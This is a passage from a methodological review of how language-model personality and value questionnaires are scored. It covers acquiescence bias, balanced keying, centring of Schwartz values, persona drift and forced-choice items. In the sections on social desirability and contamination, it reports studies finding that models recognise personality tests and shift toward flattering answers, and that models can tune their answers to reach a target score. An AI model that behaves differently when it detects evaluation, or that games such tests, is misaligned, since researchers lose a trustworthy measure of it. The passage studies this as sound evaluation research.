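so the sign shows which variance is larger. If trait and bias are independent and the noise is negligible, both F and R have the variance σ²(θ) + σ²(b). Dividing the covariance by this gives the correlation ρ, and rearranging gives the share of the variation that comes from bias:

bias share = σ²(b) / (σ²(θ) + σ²(b)) = (1 + ρ)/2

They applied this to the IPIP-NEO-300, using an archive of 20,993 people's answers and 56 models. Of the models, 46 were open, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary, including three versions each of Claude and GPT-5.4. Each model answered every item in a fresh context at a temperature of zero. Five of the open models gave the same number for every item, so Meyer and colleagues also calculated the correlations without them:

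| Trait | People | All 56 models | Without the five constant models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 | +0.63 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 | +0.57 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 | +0.74 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 | +0.55 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 | +0.59 |

For neuroticism, the bias share is (1 − 0.82)/2 = 9% among people and (1 + 0.68)/2 = 84% among models. Across the five traits, it ranges from 9% to 16% among people and from 81% to 90% among models.

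These percentages describe the differences between models, not the answers of any one model. If a group of models all had a conscientiousness of about 4, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between them, and their biases had a standard deviation of 0.2, the bias share would be 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01) = 80%, but the questionnaire would still correctly describe every model as conscientious. Developers train most assistants toward a similar character, so we should expect small trait differences between them.

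Meyer and colleagues, however, measured larger biases than in this example. Each model's absolute bias, averaged over the personality traits and several risk instruments, ranged from 0.15 to 0.99, compared with 0.09 for the average person. The mean was 0.23 for the proprietary models and 0.48 for the open ones. Most models' estimated traits lay near the midpoint, which can mean either that the models have a moderate character or that their answers depend little on what the items say.

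Among the open models, larger ones were only slightly less biased. The correlation between the size of the bias and the log of the parameter count was between −0.14 and −0.25 and was not significant for any trait. The proprietary models were significantly less biased than the open ones on agreeableness and neuroticism. Their bias matched that of the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Ten models are too few for firm conclusions about the most capable systems.

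The study also omits the conditions that matter most for measuring persona drift, since it treats each model as one respondent with no assigned persona and no earlier conversation. Assigned personas would probably increase the variation in traits and so lower the bias share, though they may not make the answers more coherent. When Sühr and colleagues had three models play a range of personas, GPT-4 separated forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items only to a limited extent, and the other two did not. Those models are now old. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was fairly stable within an inventory, but they did not measure whether 30 turns of conversation would change it.

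### Why one-sided questionnaires look reliable

Psychologists often judge a questionnaire by whether its items agree with each other. The usual statistic is Cronbach's α, which depends on the number of items n and their average correlation r after recoding:

α = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten items with an average correlation of 0.61 have an α of 0.94, which most researchers would consider excellent.

A shared bias can produce this agreement without any trait. After recoding, a forward-keyed item measures θ + b and a reverse-keyed item θ − b. Two items with the same key therefore have the covariance σ²(θ) + σ²(b) across respondents, and two items with opposite keys have σ²(θ) − σ²(b). For a long questionnaire, the average over all pairs is approximately

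σ²(θ) + (1 − 2p)² σ²(b)

When a questionnaire has no reverse-keyed items, a bias toward one end of the scale contributes as much to the apparent consistency of the answers as the trait does. Reversing half the items removes this contribution.

Meyer and colleagues tested models for this bias on 29 instruments. Five were the Big Five scales, and the other 24 were questionnaires and tasks on risk-taking that 1,507 people had completed in a laboratory. The share of reverse-keyed items ranged from zero to one half. The larger that share, the less the items agreed with each other on average, with a correlation of −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. On instruments where all or almost all the items were forward-keyed, the models' average correlation between items was 0.61 and α was between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced instruments, their average correlation between items was nearly zero.

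On one task α even fell to −0.52. The model of trait and bias allows for a negative α in a short balanced scale. With five items keyed in each direction, each item shares its key with four of the other nine and differs from five. The average covariance between items is then σ²(θ) − σ²(b)/9, which is negative if the variance of the bias is more than nine times that of the trait.

Replacing self-ratings with choices did not solve the problem. In a gambling task, for example, a model that prefers the option labeled "B" looks like a risk-taker if B is always the risky gamble. A balanced task would label the risky gamble "A" half the time. The models' bias averaged 0.51 on the risk instruments and 0.30 on the personality traits. Meyer and colleagues suggest that the bias was smaller on personality traits because the training data contain more examples of people answering personality tests.

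The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 when earlier items were kept in the context, when answers were read from token probabilities, and when the order of the options was reversed. It was also nearly the same for models with more and with fewer than 7.5 billion parameters. Models sometimes misread "not", which could also have explained the correlation, but leaving out the reverse-keyed items that contain a negation changed the personality correlations by at most 0.08.

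Reliability is therefore weak evidence in favour of a probe with few reverse-keyed items. Scores on two such questionnaires can also agree because the same bias affects both. This may explain some of the agreement between the PVQ-40 and PVQ-21 in the comparison by Song and colleagues, although their design cannot show how much.

### Agreement, "yes" and the high end of the scale

The models in the 56-model study leaned in both directions, some toward agreement and others toward disagreement, so their bias does not seem to be just a stronger form of human acquiescence. If training models to please users had caused the bias, most should have leaned toward agreement. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), a test of reasoning about probability, similarly found that some models strongly favoured "yes" on yes/no questions and others "no".

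Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, reports the reverse of the human tendency to agree. He gave five models about 38,000 question variants based on nine classification tasks, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. All the texts were legal documents, so the questions were about matters such as whether a contract clause is valid, not about the model's character. The neutral version asked the model to choose between two options, such as "Valid" and "Void". The others asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?", "Don't you agree...?" and "Do you disagree...?"

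In English, every model rejected the first option more often when it had to answer "yes" or "no" than when it chose between two options. GPT-4o, for example, chose the second option in 1,265 of 3,394 neutral questions but answered "no" to 2,145 of the plain yes/no questions. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish. With the plain yes/no form, Llama-3.1-8B rejected the first option 132% more often in German and 29% less often in Polish.

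Braun concludes that the models are biased toward the word "no" in English, whether it means agreement or disagreement. The evidence for the bias when "no" means agreement comes from the "Do you disagree" version, where the comparison is questionable. Answering "no" to this version means choosing the first option, but Braun compares the number of "no" answers with how often the model chose the second option in the neutral version.

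His counts allow a better test. "Do you agree" and "Do you disagree" work like a forward-keyed and a reverse-keyed item, so a model that answers consistently will say "yes" to exactly one question in each pair, or 50% of the time:

| Model (English) | "No" to "Do you agree" | "No" to "Do you disagree" | Share of "yes" over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,115 | 1,390 | 63% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1,978 | 734 | 60% |
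| Gemma-2-27B | 837 | 1,605 | 64% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2,105 | 269 | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 1,977 | 1,476 | 49% |

On this measure, four of the models lean toward "yes" and GPT-4o is almost neutral. The models may also have misunderstood some of the "disagree" questions, which would have a similar effect. The remaining finding is that all five models rejected the first option more often in the other English versions than in the neutral one, but even that could reflect a preference for the first option in the neutral version, where it always came first.

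The bias b in the formula has the same ambiguity, since it covers anything that pushes ratings toward one end of the scale. A model may tend to agree (a), or it may tend to choose high numbers (d). A researcher can separate the two by giving the questionnaire a second time with the scale reversed, so that 1 means strong agreement. With the normal scale, the estimated bias is a + d. With the reversed scale, after recoding so that high values again mean agreement, it is a − d. If the two estimates are 0.8 and 0.2, then a is their average, 0.5, and d is half their difference, 0.3.

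Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the scale for half the items of a questionnaire, an untested alternative that takes less work than writing reverse-keyed items. By the same calculation, this would cancel d but leave a in the score.

### False acquiescence from a scoring error

A mistake in recoding can make models look acquiescent when they are not. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, tested whether models can stand in for people in surveys. They gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them answer a 68-item questionnaire on work and organisational change as those employees would. Thirteen items were reverse-keyed. In the first version of the paper, GPT-5.4-mini appeared more acquiescent than people by 1.29 standard deviations of the human scores.

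Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, later found two errors behind this figure. First, the reverse-keyed items were already recoded in the file of human answers, while the models' answers were still raw. On the item "I usually resist new ideas", the recoded human average was 4.14 and GPT-5.4-mini's raw average was 1.97, which made the model look opposed to change. Before recoding, the human average was 1.86, so the two had answered almost identically.

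The second error was in the acquiescence index, which was the forward mean minus the reverse mean. In the notation above, this is F − R = 2(θ − m), so with raw answers it measures the trait, not the bias. Someone who agrees with everything gets zero, while someone who answers consistently gets a large value.

The two errors reinforced each other. Suppose a person and a model both answer 4 on the forward-keyed items and 2 on the reverse-keyed ones, which shows no bias. The person's reverse-keyed answers are already recoded to 4, so the person's index is 4 − 4 = 0. The model's are not recoded, so its index is 4 − 2 = 2, and it looks far more acquiescent than the person.

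Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė replaced the index with an estimate of b on a scale from 0 to 1, calculated as the average of the forward and raw reverse means, minus the midpoint. GPT-5.4-mini's excess over people fell from 1.29 to 0.21 standard deviations. Recoding the models' answers also moved GPT-5.4-mini from first place to tenth in the overall ranking. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė now recommend checking one item with a known answer before comparing scores, since "I usually resist new ideas" alone would have exposed the mismatch.

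### When models misread reversed items

The corrected scoring revealed a different problem, especially in what the October paper calls decision models. These return a probability for each point of a rating scale instead of text. The table shows how far several models' raw answers lay above or below the human averages, in standard deviations of the human bias index:

| Model | Forward-keyed items | Reverse-keyed items | Bias index |
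|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Decide Flash | +3.41 | +3.68 | +3.54 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | −0.85 | +6.20 | +2.68 |
| GPT-6 Luna (text answers) | −0.66 | +1.71 | +0.53 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (text answers) | +0.35 | +0.07 | +0.21 |

Solar Decide Flash agreed more than people with both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, the pattern expected from acquiescence. Microsoft-Decision-1 agreed slightly less than people with the forward-keyed items but far more with the reverse-keyed ones, and gave "I usually resist new ideas" an average of 3.86. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that the model answered most negated statements as if they were positive. GPT-6 Luna agreed less than people with the forward-keyed items and more with the reverse-keyed ones, so its answers to the two kinds of item differed less than people's did.

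The formula with a single b assumes that the bias is the same for both kinds of item, so it gives the wrong answer if a model misreads one kind. A persona with an extraversion of 4.2 and no bias should average 4.2 on the forward-keyed items and 1.8 on the reverse-keyed ones. If the model misreads two thirds of the reverse-keyed items and averages 4.2 on those, its reverse mean is (1.8 + 2 × 4.2)/3 = 3.4. These are the same averages as in the first example, so the formulas again give a trait of 3.4 and a bias of 0.8, but the true trait here is 4.2.

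A researcher can use the individual ratings to tell which explanation is right. A general bias should raise all the reverse-keyed ratings by a similar amount, so they would cluster around 3.4. Misreading should split them into a group near 2 and a group near 4. The researcher can check for this split once, before the study begins, and rewrite or drop the items that the model misreads.

### Balanced keying in a probe

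The standard remedy for a general bias is balanced keying, which uses as many reverse-keyed as forward-keyed items for each trait. The researcher should keep the same items at every checkpoint, because replacing one forward-keyed item with a reverse-keyed one changes p and can move the score even if the model has not changed.

Existing questionnaires are often unbalanced, but they can still give a balanced score. The researcher averages the forward-keyed items, separately averages the recoded reverse-keyed items, and then takes the mean of the two averages:

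θ = (F + (2m − R))/2

This is the trait formula in another form. It gives the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items equal total weight, however many there are of each. When the numbers are unequal, the score is noisier than an ordinary average. If every item has the same independent noise, a scale with five forward-keyed and three reverse-keyed items has a standard error about 3% larger than the ordinary average of all eight. With seven and one, it is about 50% larger, because half the score depends on a single answer.

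Studies should report the estimated bias next to the trait score at each checkpoint, because a moderate persona and one that has begun to agree with everything can both have a balanced score near 3. The bias also has to be estimated from the same questionnaire as the trait score. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias carried over less well between instruments of different types, so a correction from a personality inventory might not suit a risk questionnaire.

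Balanced keying, like balanced option order, does not exactly cancel the bias at the ends of the scale. In surveys of people, reverse-keyed items also seem to reduce validity a little, perhaps because respondents misread them.

Balancing also does not remove a tendency to give flattering answers. A model that exaggerates its sociability will agree with "is talkative" and disagree with "is reserved", so its trait score includes the exaggeration. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), reverse-keying every item reduced GPT-4's shift toward flattering answers from 0.81 to 0.38 points, which suggests that acquiescence accounted for only part of the shift.

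## Schwartz value items and the correction for scale use

Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire has no reverse-keyed items, so researchers cannot use balanced keying to correct for response bias. They usually centre each respondent's scores on that respondent's average rating instead.

### Portraits that all point the same way

In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2003) recommended the portraits to the European Social Survey because they suit people with little schooling. Respondents can say whether someone who wants a lot of money is like them without having a considered opinion about "power."

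Schwartz deliberately had respondents compare the portrait to themselves, by asking "How much like you is this person?" He argues that if they compared themselves to the portrait instead, they would think of their many other characteristics, fail to find them in the portrait and overlook the value they share with it. Rewording a portrait as "You think it is important to be rich" for a model therefore changes the task as well as the wording.

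In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (2021), Schwartz describes each PVQ-21 and PVQ-40 item as a sentence about what is important to the person, followed by one about a goal or wish. The PVQ-RR keeps only the first sentence. Some items contain a negation, such as "It is important to her never to annoy anyone", but agreeing with them still indicates more of the value, in this case conformity.

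GESIS, a German social science institute, recommends inverting the answers to the PVQ-21 before scoring, so that 6 means "very much like me". The inversion applies to every item, so it does not make any of them reverse-keyed. Skipping this step gives every centred score the wrong sign, so a persona that values security highly appears to give it low priority.

The scale is also lopsided, with four of its six labels expressing some similarity ("a little like me" and upward), because Schwartz found in pretests that people use that side more. The numerical midpoint of 3.5 falls between "a little like me" and "somewhat like me", so the trait-and-bias formula would lack a neutral midpoint even if the PVQ had reverse-keyed items.

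### What centring removes

Suppose that a respondent's true rating for value v is θ(v) and that the respondent adds the same bias b to every answer. The raw score for the value, S(v), and the mean over all items, M, are then

S(v) = θ(v) + b

M = θ̄ + b

where θ̄ is the average true rating over all items. The centred score is the difference:

C(v) = S(v) − M = θ(v) − θ̄

Centring cancels the bias exactly, whatever its size and even if it changes between checkpoints. But it also removes θ̄, so it cannot distinguish a persona that has come to care more about everything from one that has only begun to choose higher numbers.

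Schwartz accepts this loss because he thinks behaviour depends on trade-offs between values. Someone who attends church, for example, expresses tradition at the expense of hedonism. He mentions centring as an alternative to a more common correction, which controls for each person's mean rating. That method requires many respondents, so a researcher following one persona cannot use it.

### One value falls because another rose

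Centred scores are relative, so a change in one value moves all the others. Here is a questionnaire shortened to four values with one item each:

| Value | Raw, checkpoint 1 | Raw, checkpoint 2 | Centred, checkpoint 1 | Centred, checkpoint 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 5 | 5 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Benevolence | 4 | 4 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Achievement | 3 | 3 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Stimulation | 2 | 6 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
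| Mean | 3.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |

Only the rating for stimulation changed, but the other three centred scores each fell by a point. A researcher who looked only at security would report that the persona had become less concerned with safety.

The effect is smaller in a full questionnaire. If the raw score of a value with a share w of the items rises by Δ, its centred score rises by (1 − w)Δ and every other centred score falls by wΔ. In the PVQ-RR each value has 3 of the 57 items, so a two-point rise in one lowers the others by about 0.1. In the PVQ-21 universalism has 3 of the 21 items, so the same rise lowers the others by 0.29. The shares add up when several values rise together. If the raw scores on four of ten equally long scales rise by two points, the centred scores on the other six fall by 0.8.

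Researchers can guard against this by reporting the raw scores and the mean rating at each checkpoint alongside the centred scores. In the example, the raw scores show that only stimulation moved. Raw scores help less when all the ratings rise together, because the rise could be a bias or a real change.

### Whether the mean rating carries information

Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, argue that researchers discard each person's mean rating too readily. In a survey of 54,673 adults in 29 European countries, people with higher mean value ratings also reported a stronger sense of direction in life (a correlation of 0.22) and more positive feelings about themselves (0.24). Borg and Bardi suggest that such people are more "value-guided" in general. Centring can also reverse a finding, as it did for security, whose correlation with a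 sense of direction was 0.07 with raw ratings and −0.08 with centred ones.

Response bias could also explain this result, since someone who tends to choose high numbers will do so for both values and well-being. The mean rating predicted how often people met friends (0.09) or attended religious services (0.07) less strongly, which fits both explanations. Borg and Bardi leave open whether researchers should centre. According to the scoring manual for the PVQ-RR, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data* (2016), whether to centre depends on the analysis.

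The case for centring is stronger for language models, because so much of the variation between models on the personality items came from bias. But a mean that rises during a conversation is still worth reporting, whatever its cause.

### Where centring fails

Centring, like counterbalancing, does not fully cancel the bias near the ends of the scale. Suppose the same four values have true ratings of 5, 4, 3 and 2, and a bias of 2 appears at the second checkpoint. The ratings should become 7, 6, 5 and 4, but the scale ends at 6, so the model answers 6, 6, 5 and 4. The centred score for security falls from 1.5 to 0.75, which ties it with benevolence, and the one for achievement rises from −0.5 to −0.25, although the persona's values have not changed. If the model rated everything 6, all the centred scores would be zero, and the persona would seem to have no priorities.

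This may have happened in one of Rozen and colleagues' tests. When GPT-4 answered under assigned names at a temperature of zero, five of the 19 values tied for first with a centred average of 0.66. GPT-4 could have produced this tie by giving all five the top rating in nearly every run, but a tie at a lower rating would look identical after centring.

Centring also does not correct for changes in the spread of answers. If a model that used options 2 to 5 starts using only 3 and 4, its centred scores shrink toward zero. Schwartz treats differences in spread between people as real, a sign of how sharply they distinguish between their values, but in a model they might just as well reflect a habit of choosing middle options. Centring does not remove a tendency to give flattering answers either.

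### The circle as a test of coherence

Researchers can also use the circle of values to check whether a set of answers makes sense. The ten values run round the circle in the order power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Power and achievement are neighbours because both serve a person's own success. Achievement and benevolence conflict because pursuing one's own success tends to get in the way of helping others.

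To test whether values form the circle Schwartz predicted, researchers correlate every pair of values across many respondents. They then use multidimensional scaling, which places the values on a flat map so that strongly correlated values lie close together. Human answers usually produce a rough circle in the predicted order.

Schwartz reports that all ten values occupied distinct regions of the map in 79% of samples for the PVQ-21, 44% for the PVQ-40 and 80% for the PVQ-RR. The PVQ-21 had an advantage because its samples all exceeded 1,000 people, while most of the others had 150 to 300. Slight overlap between values on a model's map is therefore weak evidence that its answers are incoherent.

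Centring affects this test too. In most of Borg and Bardi's six samples, nearly all the raw correlations between values were positive. Centring lowers them and would make even unrelated values correlate negatively. With ten independent values of equal length and variance, every pair would correlate at −1/9, or about −0.11. So a negative correlation between power and benevolence is not enough to show that a model treats them as opposites. But this artefact is the same for every pair, so it cannot put the values in the right order.

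A single persona at a single checkpoint produces only one set of scores, so researchers have to run the test across many personas or many runs to get the variation a correlation needs.

### When models reproduce the circle

Rozen and colleagues ran it on six models, including GPT-4, Gemini Pro and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Each model answered the PVQ-RR 300 times per prompt, at a temperature of 0 and again at 0.7. They used five prompts:

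- Basic: only the questionnaire's instructions.
- Names: a title and surname to answer as.
- Demographic: an age, gender, occupation and hobby.
- Persona: a description of two or three sentences that the model had written earlier.
- Value Anchor: a person who holds one value, for example "obeying all rules and laws".

They took the anchor phrases from a different values questionnaire, so the prompt did not simply repeat a PVQ item. They then rotated each model's map to match the human one as closely as possible and added up the squared distances between the two positions of each value. A score of 0 would mean identical maps. These are the results at a temperature of 0.7:

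| Model | Basic | Names | Demographic | Persona | Value Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Across both temperatures, the Value Anchor prompt gave the best or joint-best fit in 11 of 12 cases. With this prompt, the models rated the named value highest, its neighbours on the circle nearly as high, and the opposite values lowest. The Basic prompt mostly did badly.

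The results from the Basic prompt only partly support Rozen and colleagues' conclusion that models cannot be treated as individuals with a coherent set of priorities. They report that this prompt tended to produce either inconsistent answers or hardly any variation between runs. The test depends on variation between runs, so a model that gave the same perfectly coherent answers 300 times would not produce a circle either.

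The average order of importance was much easier to reproduce. Many combinations of model and prompt, including some with poor maps, had a rank correlation above 0.8 with the human order. The success of the Value Anchor prompt shows that models can infer from one value how a person would probably rate the other 18, but not that they would still do so after a long conversation.

### Values after a conversation

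In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) gave the PVQ-40 to 21 models after short simulated conversations. In the main experiment, each model played 60 characters from Tolkien's Middle-earth and, separately, 50 famous people. A second copy of the same model played a user who wrote one sentence at a time. The opening message set one of five topics: a joke, a poem, a grammar correction, the Battle of Hastings or a game of chess. After three more messages, the researchers put each of the 40 items into its own copy of the conversation, with the six options in random order. They took the most probable option letter as the answer and centred the scores.

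The study used two measures of stability that compare conversations on different topics. Rank-order stability is the correlation between the personas' ranking on one value after one topic and their ranking after another. It is high if the personas mostly keep their order, for example if Gandalf scores above Gollum on benevolence after discussing either chess or poetry. Ipsative stability is the correlation between the ranking of one persona's ten values after one topic and their ranking after another.

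Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct had the highest rank-order stability, 0.43 for the Tolkien characters and 0.50 for the famous people. In long-term studies of humans, stability was higher, at 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.66 between 20 and 28, so the personas' order changed more with the topic than people's did over those years.

Kovač and colleagues then extended the conversations to 43 messages, but only for Mixtral and the Tolkien characters. Rank-order stability fell from 0.42 to 0.16, with almost no further decline after message 35. Ipsative stability stayed high throughout. Both results are consistent with all the characters drifting toward the same values. To check this, Kovač and colleagues estimated a neutral profile by giving Mixtral the questionnaire with no persona and no conversation. As the conversations grew longer, the characters' profiles moved closer to the neutral profile.

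If the noise stayed constant, the spread between characters would have had to shrink by roughly half to explain the drop in rank-order correlation. This estimate treats the correlation as the share of variance due to stable differences between characters, which makes the variance of those differences 0.42/0.58 = 0.72 times the noise variance at the start and 0.16/0.84 = 0.19 times at the end. The noise could instead have grown, for instance because Mixtral's answers depended less on the items and more on the option letters. But because the options were in random order, that would also have scrambled each character's values and lowered ipsative stability.

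Ipsative stability alone would not have shown the drift, because it compared topics at the same conversation length. If a persona changes in the same way whatever the topic, its values are still in the same order after each topic. Detecting drift requires comparing each profile with the one from before the conversation. Kovač and colleagues did this for the order of the characters, and the similarity to the original order also declined.

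The newest of the 21 models was a version of GPT-3.5 from January 2024, and only Mixtral was tested with an assigned persona in conversations longer than a few messages. The results are therefore a poor guide to how well current models keep a persona's values.

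## Forced-choice items and socially desirable answers

Balanced keying and centring can cancel a bias toward one end of the scale, but neither removes socially desirable responding, the tendency to choose the answer that makes the best impression instead of the accurate one. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to Edwards, who in 1953 described a link between how desirable people judge a trait to be and how likely they are to claim it. Later researchers wrote scales to detect it, using statements such as "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake", and few people can honestly answer "true" to many of them.

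On the Big Five, flattery pushes openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness up and neuroticism down.

### One item at a time or twenty together

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues measured this tendency in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* by changing how many items a model saw at once. They split a 100-item Big Five questionnaire into batches of between one and 20 items, opened a new session for each batch and asked for ratings from 1 to 5. GPT-4's scores moved as follows:

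| Trait | One item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

All five of GPT-4's scores moved in the socially desirable direction, and the seven other models' scores did the same to a lesser degree. Going from one item to ten shifted the other models' scores by between 0.18 human standard deviations (Llama 2) and 0.98 (Llama 3), compared with 1.06 for GPT-4.

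Salecha and colleagues think the models recognised the test. After five randomly chosen items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time, while PaLM 2 did so 55% of the time and GPT-3.5 45%. Telling GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey shifted its answers to single items about as much as showing it five items together. The answers were also internally consistent, with α above 0.8 for every trait, so the usual reliability check would not have exposed the problem.

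The experiment does not show which set of scores is more accurate. GPT-4's single-item averages all lie between 2.87 and 3.64, near the middle of the scale. These could be accurate self-descriptions or noncommittal answers given for lack of context. Either way, a researcher who put one item in each side copy at the first checkpoint and 20 at the next would see GPT-4's conscientiousness score rise by almost a point with no change in the persona.

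O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, repeated the comparison with four newer models and different questionnaires. The models played a random member of the public and answered questions about anxiety, depression, drinking and lifestyle, either one item per call or a whole questionnaire at once. O'Malley ran each combination 100 times. In the table, the number before the arrow is the average with isolated items and the number after it the average with the whole questionnaire. High scores are bad except on lifestyle:

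| Model | Anxiety (0–21) | Depression (0–27) | Alcohol | Lifestyle (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 15.8 → 7.7 | 17.5 → 5.6 | 2.5 → 5.2 | 61.6 → 75.2 |
| GPT-4o | 13.0 → 7.6 | 13.5 → 7.3 | 3.0 → 2.7 | 64.4 → 72.6 |
| o1-mini | 14.1 → 8.5 | 14.6 → 8.7 | 13.1 → 10.3 | 60.9 → 72.8 |
| o1 | 13.3 → 10.1 | 13.5 → 11.2 | 11.7 → 7.2 | 59.6 → 70.8 |
| General population | about 3 | about 3 | 3.8 | 73.9 |

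Fourteen of the 16 shifts were significant and in the flattering direction. Both exceptions were about alcohol, where GPT-4o's answers barely changed and GPT-4o mini's answers indicated more drinking when it was given all the questions.

The bottom row makes it harder to call the shift a "bias", because the whole-questionnaire score is nearly always closer to the population average, where a random member of the public should be. O'Malley uses the averages only for orientation, since the people behind them differ from the vaguely described persona. O'Malley also lists other explanations for the shift, including that a longer prompt may push the model toward a clinical register and that a mixture of items may pull its answers toward the middle of the scale. The isolated answers about anxiety and depression were already near the middle, as would happen if a model without context chose a middling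 option, but the alcohol answers do not fit that explanation.

*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports GPT-5's average BFI scores over 20 runs. GPT-5 scored higher than people on conscientiousness (4.69 vs. 3.55) and agreeableness (4.27 vs. 3.66), and lower on neuroticism (2.11 vs. 3.04). Its extraversion score was close to the human average (3.10 vs. 3.18), so its answers are not more flattering than people's on every trait. These averages cannot distinguish socially desirable answering from accurate self-description, because developers do train assistants to be careful and polite.

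Models may be able to recognise a test without seeing a batch of items. Han, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* that models had memorised items from inventories such as the PVQ-40 and could adjust their answers to reach a target score.

### Pairing statements of equal desirability

A forced-choice item asks which of two or more statements fits better. If the statements are equally flattering, no choice makes the respondent look better than another, so the choice should depend on which statement is more accurate. This is useful in hiring, where applicants have good reason to exaggerate. According to *Forced-choice personality measurement to reduce faking in personnel selection* (2024), the format often reduces faking there, although most studies give little information about which groups of statements resist faking.

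Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, built such a questionnaire for models. They started with 98 Big Five statements. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rated every statement 30 times for how desirable the characteristic it describes is for an adult, from 1 (very undesirable) to 9 (very desirable). To check these ratings, they had both models rate 100 adjectives that humans had already rated, and each model's ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.95.

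An optimisation program then selected 30 pairs. The two statements in a pair always measure different traits, each trait appears 12 times, and the desirability ratings within a pair differ by at most 0.18. Some examples:

| Statement | Trait and key | Desirability | Statement | Trait and key | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do things according to a plan | Conscientiousness, forward | 7.93 | Have a vivid imagination | Openness, forward | 7.93 |
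| Respect others | Agreeableness, forward | 9.00 | Remain calm under pressure | Neuroticism, reverse | 9.00 |
| Get back at others | Agreeableness, reverse | 1.03 | Shirk my duties | Conscientiousness, reverse | 1.03 |

The respondent compares two statements on a seven-point scale, from 1 ("LEFT statement describes me much more accurately") to 7 (the same for the right statement). The statements are matched on desirability, but the match holds only for the question the raters answered, which was about adults in general. In the middle of a coding session, planning may seem more desirable than a vivid imagination. A conversation that changes what counts as a good impression can therefore bring back the difference in desirability that the pairing removed.

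Researchers also use "forced choice" in a different sense, for any format with fixed options that does not let the model decline or answer in its own words. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, uses the term this way and reports that researchers disagree about which direction such formats shift answers. A Likert item with refusals blocked is a forced choice in this sense, yet a model can still give every flattering statement the top rating. By contrast, Okada and colleagues' scale lets a model decline to choose between two statements by answering "About the same", but the model cannot raise its scores by agreeing with both.

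### Why counting choices gives ipsative scores

The simplest way to score choices is to count them. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, had models rank three statements by how similar each was to the model. A forward-keyed statement scores 1 if the model ranks it first, 0 if second and −1 if last, and the signs are reversed for a reverse-keyed statement.

Here is one such triplet, with a forward-keyed statement for each of three traits. "Fit" is how well the statement really describes the persona on a scale from 1 to 7, which the researcher never observes:

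| Trait | Fit, checkpoint 1 | Fit, checkpoint 2 | Points, checkpoint 1 | Points, checkpoint 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 5 | 7 | +1 | +1 |
| Agreeableness | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Extraversion | 2 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| Sum | 11 | 17 | 0 | 0 |

When a persona ranks three statements in a forced-choice item, one statement always gets +1, one gets 0 and one gets −1, so the total is fixed. Scores with a fixed total are called ipsative. They show which of a persona's traits are stronger than its others, but not how strong any of them is. If a persona becomes much more conscientious, agreeable and extraverted by equal amounts, its scores stay the same.

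Centred value scores are also ipsative, but the researcher still has the raw ratings, which record the level of endorsement that a ranking leaves out.

As with centred values, the fixed total also makes unrelated traits look opposed. For five scores with the same variance, the average correlation between them is −0.25. Two personas with the same ranking also get the same points, even if one is vivid and the other bland.

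### Rankings and ratings on the same statements

Li and colleagues gave the 120 statements of the IPIP-NEO-120 to six models in both formats. For the rankings, they matched statements to within two points on a ten-point desirability scale, a much looser match than Okada and colleagues', and arranged them into five sets of 40 triplets. They presented every triplet in all six possible orders. They also had the models rate each statement on its own, ten times, from 1 to 7.

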